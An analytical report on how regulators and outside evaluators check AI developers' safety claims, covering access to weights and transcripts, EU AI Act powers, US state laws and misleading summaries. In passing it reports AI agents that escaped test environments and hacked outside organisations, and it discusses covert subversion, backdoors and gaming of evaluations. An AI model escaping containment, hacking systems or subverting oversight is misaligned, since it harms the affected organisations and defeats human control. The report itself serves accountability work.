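# Checking AI developers' compliance from complete weights and transcripts or from summaries

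## What is being checked, and from what evidence

AI developers make claims about their models to governments, customers and the public. A developer may say that its model refuses to help build weapons, that it tested the model before release, or that it kept certain material out of the training data. Checking compliance means finding out whether such claims are true and whether the facts meet the standard set by a law or a promise. A regulator can work from an account the developer writes, from items the developer selects, or from the complete underlying material, including the model itself and the unedited records of its tests. Powers to demand this evidence differ between jurisdictions, and outside experts have so far done much of the checking under contracts with developers. In this report, "inspector" means anyone who checks compliance, whether a regulator, an expert acting for one,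 or an independent evaluator.

Outside auditing of AI developers is new, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. Access has since widened. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups see saved versions of its models, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

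### Four kinds of claim

Compliance claims differ in the sort of fact that would make them true.

- A behaviour claim concerns what a model does: it refuses certain requests, or it makes a dangerous error less than once in a thousand uses.
- A testing claim concerns which tests the developer ran and what they found.
- A training claim concerns how the developer made the model: from what data, by what methods, with how much computing power.
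- An identity claim concerns which model is in use, and in particular whether the model an inspector examined is the one that customers or the developer's own staff are running.

Developers often conflate these claims. For example, "Our product is safe, because it failed only 2% of our tests" uses a testing claim to support a behaviour claim. It also relies on an unstated identity claim, that the tested model is the product.

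Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI shows that different claims need different evidence. Apollo, one of OpenAI's four assessors, tests whether AI models could covertly work against their developers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the terms of the assessment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide training data and records of interventions in training for the first of these questions and flagged behaviours for the third, and Apollo could not answer either question from the records meant for the other.

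### Artefacts, summaries and selections

An artefact is a digital object that a developer produces while building, testing or running a model, such as training data, code or test logs. A complete artefact is the whole object, exactly as the developer's systems produced it. A summary is the developer's own account of an artefact, such as a score, a report or a paragraph describing the training data. A selected component is a genuine part of an artefact, chosen by the developer or by a search rule.

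The two artefacts that come up most often are model weights and evaluation transcripts. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, hundreds of billions of them in large models. Together with the code that runs them, they determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has both the weights and the code can run the model at will and alter it. Nobody can read the weights like a document, because they have no labels or index showing what the model has learned. An evaluation transcript is much easier to read. It is the step-by-step record of one test run, with the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and, where the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote out before answering.

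Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 2% of 500 safety tests.

An inspector who has only the score can calculate that 2% of 500 tests is ten failures. If the tests were a fair sample of the situations that matter, the underlying failure rate is probably between about 1% and 3.6% (a 95% confidence interval). The inspector cannot tell who graded the answers, or whether a "failure" was a rude answer or usable instructions for a poison.

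Next the developer adds ten transcripts of its own choosing, and the model passes in all ten. The inspector now knows what some of the tests looked like but has learned almost nothing about the failure rate, because the developer could have found ten passes even if the model had failed 490 of the 500 tests. Ten transcripts that the inspector drew at random would be better evidence, though still limited. If the model had failed 100 of the 500 tests, a random ten would include at least one failure about nine times in ten. But a random ten would hardly distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 5% rate, because it would contain no failures about 82% of the time at 2% and 60% of the time at 5%.

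An inspector who has all 500 transcripts can recount the failures and regrade every answer. The inspector can also find other kinds of errors, such as a "pass" in which a broken tool stopped the model before it could do harm. But the inspector can't tell from the transcripts whether the developer ran only 500 tests or ran 2,000 and kept the best 500.

With the weights and the software to run them, the inspector can ask the model new questions, including ones the developer never thought of. If the inspector also has the test prompts and grading rules, they can repeat the 500 tests. A model's answers usually vary from run to run, so a repeat might produce seven failures or thirteen even if nobody misreported the results. But the weights contain no log of past tests, so a developer that had run none could hand over the same file.

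How much evidence is enough depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They write *f* for the model and *g* for a measure of how far it exceeds the permitted limit, so the model complies if and only if *g(f)* ≤ 0. If a rule allowed a 3% failure rate, *g(f)* would be the true failure rate minus 3%. An inspector who presumes compliance would pass a model that failed ten of 500 tests, because an observed failure rate of 2% gives no grounds to reject *g(f)* ≤ 0. An inspector who presumes non-compliance would not approve the same model, because the result is too weak to reject *g(f)* > 0. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would fail ten or fewer of 500 tests more than 10% of the time, which is too often for the usual 5% standard. Cen and Alur conclude that a presumption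 of compliance gives the developer no reason to volunteer more evidence, while a presumption of non-compliance gives it a strong one.

### Access to a model, and information about it

An inspector can study a model without having a copy of it. With black-box access, the inspector can only send inputs and see outputs, as an ordinary ChatGPT user does. White-box access lets the inspector examine and modify the internals, including the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a model computes while it processes an input). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component.

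Researchers define "white-box access" differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include training data, as do Brundage and colleagues. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts training data, source code, documentation and internal test findings in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The narrower definition of "white-box" is safer for compliance work, because a developer can give access to a model's internals while withholding its training data and test records.

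Cen and Alur sort access by the thing the auditor gets to see, and distinguish four:

- the training data;
- the training procedure, meaning the recipe by which the developer made the model, including the objective it optimised and how it chose among candidate versions;
- the model "skeleton", meaning the architecture and the way the parts of the system connect, without the weights;
- the trained model, with access ranging from black-box queries up to the weights.

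Auditors can learn something useful from the training data, the training procedure or the model's architecture. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have forced the company to justify the weighting. But the same data, procedure or architecture can yield many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so auditors need the trained model to determine how it behaves. Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access to the trained model is the minimum for a meaningful audit. They concede that auditors cannot use this access to learn about the developer's process or intentions, which often matter for legal culpability.

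They also go too far in writing that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The results are faithful only if the system behind the interface is the one in use and behaves the same way under test, and their own list of open problems includes ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about the model, and time, which negotiations over "access" tend to blur together. They combine these into three levels and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

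| Level in Charnock and colleagues | Access to the model | Information about the model | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries before release, with written reasoning visible, safety filters switched off on request, and versions without safety training | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the model's standing instructions; how its safeguards work; the developer's assertions about its own test results | At least 20 |
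| AL2 | Adds further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, and output probabilities | Adds detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods and of deployment settings | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Adds white-box access to the model's internals and full access to its safety filters | Adds full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 |

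On this scale, an evaluator receives the developer's own transcripts only at the top level, alongside white-box access. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, so an evaluator could receive one without the other. But they doubt that one sort of access can replace another. They argue that a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) may be very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset.

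Most actual arrangements have been near the bottom of the table. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the final model and a "railfree" version and read the model's raw reasoning. It also had OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire, which is a summary. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. That has begun to change. OpenAI's November agreements include one with the company Goodfire to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, as thezvi reported.

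### Complete relative to a claim

Whether an artefact is complete depends on the claim being checked. An inspector with the full weights has the whole model but no record of its tests. A full set of transcripts can establish what happened in those tests, but it provides little evidence about the training data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a hypothetical example of an investigation after an incident. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the database the assistant consults, a malicious instruction hidden in its input, a model update, or a weak check on its ability to make transactions. The firm has logs and the database but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether the training data was to blame. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to infer the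 cause from them, with much lower confidence. Giving the regulator the weights would help with one or two of the five explanations, but it would not reveal a corrupted database entry, because the database is not part of the weights.

Even a claim about behaviour can require evidence beyond the weights. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the item examined but wrong about the risk. One of their examples is configuration drift, where the same weights can behave quite differently once a developer changes the standing instructions, relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. An inspector checking a claim about a product therefore needs those settings as well. Brundage and colleagues also describe a "completeness problem", which is confirming that the developer has disclosed every relevant system and training run. No artefact can settle this by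 itself, because a file holds no evidence that other files do not exist. An inspector also needs evidence that the model examined is the one deployed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, would give the regulator white-box access so that it could repeat any experiment open to the developer, but treats proving that the developer will deploy that same model as a separate and significant challenge.

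### The dispute over disclosure

Developers have several reasons for withholding material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. Charnock and colleagues note that test transcripts can also be hazardous, because a record of a biology test may contain information about specific pathogens. Privacy law and export controls restrict some disclosures even when the developer is willing to make them. Copies of weights are also an obvious target for theft.

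Inspectors want the material itself because relying on a summary means trusting the developer they are inspecting. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders who rely on public information can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR has argued that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. It also criticises OpenAI's terms with Apollo, which let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

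The two sets of reasons often apply to the same documents. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past negotiations, who told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic responded by admitting six METR staff to its offices and internal systems, but it kept customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits and reserved the right to make narrow redactions. In a separate project, METR reviewed sensitive internal data and concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the published report, which left outside readers with something close to a summary. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development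 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them on the grounds that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up too.

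## What the law lets regulators demand

European Union law lets regulators go beyond a developer's summaries and get access to the complete model, but to check compliance they normally have to ask for information first. State laws on advanced AI in California and New York require only summaries. A bill in the US Congress would let the federal government demand weights, code and training data.

The main EU rules are the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce these provisions on 2 August 2026. The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which it calls models "with systemic risk" because any harm they cause could spread widely.

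### Documentation and Model Reports

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, which it must keep for the authorities, and to write and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission wants the summary to help copyright holders work out whether a developer may have used their material, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

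Developers of models with systemic risk have to report more. Many of them follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that spells out how to meet the Act's duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer that has not signed must show compliance some other way. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report must contain:

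- a description of the model, how the developer trained it and on what data, which versions are in use, and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions);
- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all results of evaluations relevant to the systemic risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's full abilities;
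- the safety and security measures in place, including the limitations of the safety measures;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality duties allow;
- a high-level description of how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months.

Nearly all of this is summary, but the developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any individual test run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks, the developer must supply a "sufficiently large number" of random samples.

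Five samples are too few to check a failure rate. Even if a model fails 20% of its tests, five samples will contain no failures about a third of the time. At a 2% failure rate, the AI Office would need about 149 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Five samples are still useful for seeing what a test looked like and whether the scoring made sense. But the developer draws them, and the Code's sampling rule includes no way to prove that the draw was random.

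The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. A developer can satisfy this with black-box access, which lets evaluators test the models' behaviour themselves but doesn't give them the records behind the developer's own results.

### From information requests to evaluation

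Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to produce its documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. "Any additional information" looks broad enough to cover unedited evaluation transcripts, provided the Commission can explain why it needs them.

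The European Commission's *Article 92*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself on two grounds. The first is to assess compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The second ground does not require that the information be insufficient, and the words "in particular" suggest that the AI Office can investigate without waiting for the panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards before asking for access.

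Article 92 refers to access through APIs (interfaces for sending requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, makes clear that the European Commission can ask for weights.

Under Article 2 of that regulation, the Commission issues a decision that names the components it wants to examine, the technical means of access and the deadline. The decision can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, which matter because an inspector who needs 50,000 test runs could do little with an interface that allowed 100 a day. The access may include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. It may extend to every level of access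 the developer gives its own employees.

The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. A filter that blocked the inspector's test prompts would be one such constraint. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the inspector's activity, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the prompts, learn what the tests measured and train the model to pass them.

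The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand weights merely because they are on the list. Access could also mean that an inspector examines the weights on the developer's own machines instead of receiving a copy, which would reduce the risk of theft.

Article 2 is also limited to access to the model. Its list covers at least the white-box access in Charnock and colleagues' top level, but it doesn't mention the developer's internal test transcripts or the detailed breakdown of its training data, which that level also includes. The Commission could argue that employee-level access covers them, since employees can read test logs, but a developer could reply that a test log is not an element of the model. Article 91 seems the safer basis for demanding transcripts. An inspector would probably need both articles to compare old results with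 new tests of the same model.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or other developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could make it harder to appoint METR or Apollo Research, both of which have had recent agreements with leading developers. Such agreements do not automatically disqualify an expert, but the evaluators with the most experience of inside access are likely to have them.

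### The first requests

The AI Office began with written questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. One set covered model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Another, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither taken the first step of publishing a detailed training summary nor joined informal talks about compliance.

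OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Financial Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had briefed the Commission by the end of July. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). That judgement did not meet the Article 92 condition, which concerns information gathered under Article 91, so the AI Office would have to find the replies to its formal requests insufficient.

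On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, but might not decide until January. The Commission had asked for details of the breaches and whether they affected EU-based organisations. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported the same position on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

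Under the implementing regulation, the Commission opens formal proceedings with a view to a possible fine. Opening them would not in itself give it access to either company's models, and it can use its powers to request information and evaluate models before then. In an urgent case, it can even order a model kept off the market before opening proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. The Commission could therefore seek weights without a formal investigation, or fine a developer without examining any weights.

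### Models still in testing

The agent incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Scannell calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

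A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. But the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could also argue that the incidents amounted to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

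Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, have argued that current rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

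The wording favours Scannell where a developer tests a model and never releases it. The Commission has a stronger case if the developer later releases the model, because the developer would then have to account for how it managed risks during development. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read the Act as covering most models that a developer's staff use in their work, even if customers cannot buy them. They point out that the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use". A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into such a system.

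The dispute affects what evidence the AI Office can demand. If a model under test is not legally a general-purpose AI model, Article 92 gives the Commission no right to its weights. The Commission could still ask about the risk management of the developer's released models, and the answers might cover the same staff, test systems and containment measures. But it would have to rely on documents to investigate the model that caused the incident, unless the developer voluntarily gave access to it.

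Kwon and Casper note that a signatory must submit a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. If the developer fails to report an incident, the AI Office may have no reason to ask for more information. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

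### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 74, national authorities get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets, where relevant and necessary for their task. They can see source code only after making a reasoned request. They must need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the rules, and they must first have exhausted checks based on the data and documentation, or found those checks insufficient.

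Annex VII applies when a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, assesses a high-risk system. The body can examine the datasets, and it can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the developer's. It can demand the trained model and its parameters only after it has tried all other reasonable ways of checking conformity and they have proved insufficient.

An inspector of a high-risk system therefore gets the training data early and the weights last. For a general-purpose model, the AI Office can seek the weights once the developer's information proves insufficient, without having to exhaust every alternative. The high-risk approach suits checking whether a hiring system's training data represented women fairly, because the dataset is the best place to look. It is less suited to finding hidden behaviour that may have left no obvious trace in the data.

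Authorities have not yet been able to use this order of access to enforce the high-risk requirements. Help Net Security reports that the EU postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report on models before release. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly reports that need not include the underlying evaluation data, details of the method or raw incident logs. The Act gives the state no mechanism for independently verifying the summaries.

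SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator might later need that information, but an unredacted safety framework is still the developer's own account, and keeping it does not preserve the test transcripts behind the developer's conclusions.

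The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended Act is less demanding and largely follows California's law. Kwon and Casper find that both laws provide for quarterly summaries without independent verification, although New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days. New York also requires large developers to register, so the state can see which companies to watch, but not which models they are using internally.

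The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go much further. Senators introduced it in September 2025, and it was still a proposal when Kwon and Casper analysed it in January 2026. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. The department would not first have to show that a developer's summaries were insufficient. The bill would also bar developers that had not complied from releasing their models.

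Kwon and Casper point out that this threat is weak against a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself. The bill defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to the model, so the government would have no release to block. The department would also need to know that the company was covered by the bill before it could ask for anything.

US regulators can already demand some internal documents under general consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents in October, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. These demands do not give the agency a standing right to run and test a model.

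### Escalating by steps

The main argument for starting with documents is proportionality. Many questions do not require access to a model. For example, the AI Office can check whether a developer has published a training summary without inspecting the weights. The implementing regulation cites proportionality as a reason for requiring the Commission to specify the access it wants. It also requires appointed experts to protect business secrets and maintain security protocols, because an inspector with weights or source code could expose a company's most valuable property.

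The AI Office also has too few staff to examine the internals of every model on the market. It had about 125 employees in October, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei considers that far too few for the risks. Written answers can help the office decide which models and claims deserve more attention.

The main argument against escalation is that the developer gets to frame the evidence first. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 2% of tests, but the grader was too lenient and passed many dangerous answers. The report might be clear and detailed and answer every question. The AI Office could reasonably find it sufficient and never look at the transcripts that would reveal the mistake. A vague answer would be more likely to trigger an evaluation than a confident wrong one. The threat of a fine discourages deliberate deception but does little to reveal errors the developer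 hasn't noticed.

Escalation also takes time. In December, about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. During such a delay, a developer might change the model or delete old test logs, which Article 92 does not require it to preserve. Factors outside the Act can also slow access. The New Indian Express reported that it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said in a September article quoted by Soares that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

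These objections are weaker for models with systemic risk, because the AI Office can use the second ground in Article 92 without finding the developer's information insufficient. Even on the first ground, it could argue that a summary it cannot check is insufficient. Developers would probably contest that reading, since it would make almost any summary grounds for an evaluation.

The AI Office could also reduce the framing problem without asking for weights. In its first Article 91 request, it could choose a few important evaluations and require the complete transcripts alongside the developer's report. The developer would still write the report, but the AI Office could check the grading against the transcripts before deciding whether the information was sufficient.

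## What summaries and selected results leave out

A developer's summary can mislead an inspector even if every number in it is true. Averages hide rare failures. A report may omit the test conditions that would show a test was weak. A developer may also redact the most important evidence or choose which results to report. Better reporting can fix some of these problems, but selective reporting is hard to detect even for an inspector who has the code and data behind the reported result.

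### Rare failures

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts and reports that it failed 1% of them. The 100 failures could be spread across all kinds of prompts, or they could be all 100 of the test's Zulu prompts. A breakdown by language would distinguish the two cases, but someone would first have to think to check language.

An average failure rate is the right figure for checking some claims, such as a developer's promise that its model makes a dangerous error less than once in a thousand uses. It is little use for checking a claim that something has never happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four incidents in that many transcripts would make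 no visible difference to an average.

A score also depends on what the developer counts as a failure. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counted refusals as successes, but it would fail people who needed help.

### Weak tests

A weak test appears to support a developer's claim that its model cannot do something dangerous. The inspector therefore needs to know how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation.

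In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results to support their claims that their models were not too dangerous. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, found that the companies usually did not explain why the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of its four biology tests, but OpenAI did not say why it still considered the model to be below its danger threshold. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice biology tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

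Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation:

- On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test went from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

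Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show how far a score can move, but not how often developers underestimate their models.

A model's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. The 65% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry and recognise success, and the 10% figure to a customer who needs the right answer first time. If a summary gives only one figure and omits the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether it is the chance of success on one attempt or over several.

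Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, focus on whether the developer ran its tests before or after adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a model completes 3% of a set of weapons tasks with its safeguards on. If it completes 4% with them off, it probably lacks the ability. If it completes 80% with them off, its safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and anyone who gets around them has a dangerous tool. A reader who sees only the 3% figure can't tell which is the case. Reporting only the 80% figure would also mislead, by making a well-protected product look dangerous. Bowen and colleagues examined leading developers' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely evaluated both versions. They want developers to disclose both sets of results to approved government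 bodies.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which drew on an unredacted copy of the report, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a staff survey. In its summary, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and METR thought the survey provided little evidence anyway, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse.

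METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If it had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed. An inspector who finds a summary inadequate should therefore ask for more evidence before concluding that the claim is false.

### Redacted evidence

Outsiders rarely get to compare a public safety report with the private version. METR did this twice in the autumn of 2026, for different sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

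The first comparison concerned misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

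The withheld examples weakened one of the reasons for believing the conclusion but did not overturn it. If a later model is more capable, developers will no longer be able to point to limited abilities as a reason for reassurance and will have to rely more on monitoring. A reader of the public report would have expected too much of monitoring. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

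The second comparison concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a factor above two was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

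The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. Using the private report and other internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

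METR estimated the speed-up at about 2 times, higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published in the technical report for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who could study only released models would therefore have underestimated the speed-up.

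In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, which was not redacted, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but Brinsa notes that other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement also drew on the redacted material, so outside readers can't tell whether they would have agreed with it.

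METR reduces this problem by negotiating the right to say whether redactions affected its findings. The November assessment included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, METR could say that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers then know whether they are missing something important, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence.

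### The lowest of 20 scores

Selection can mislead even when nobody redacts anything. For example, a rule might allow a model to fail at most 15% of a safety test. A developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 20%, so none complies. The developer tests each version on about 180 questions, which gives a standard error of three percentage points, so about two-thirds of the scores will fall between 17% and 23%.

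Any one version has about a 5% chance of scoring below 15% by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 62%, if their errors are independent. The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the lowest score averages about 14.4%:

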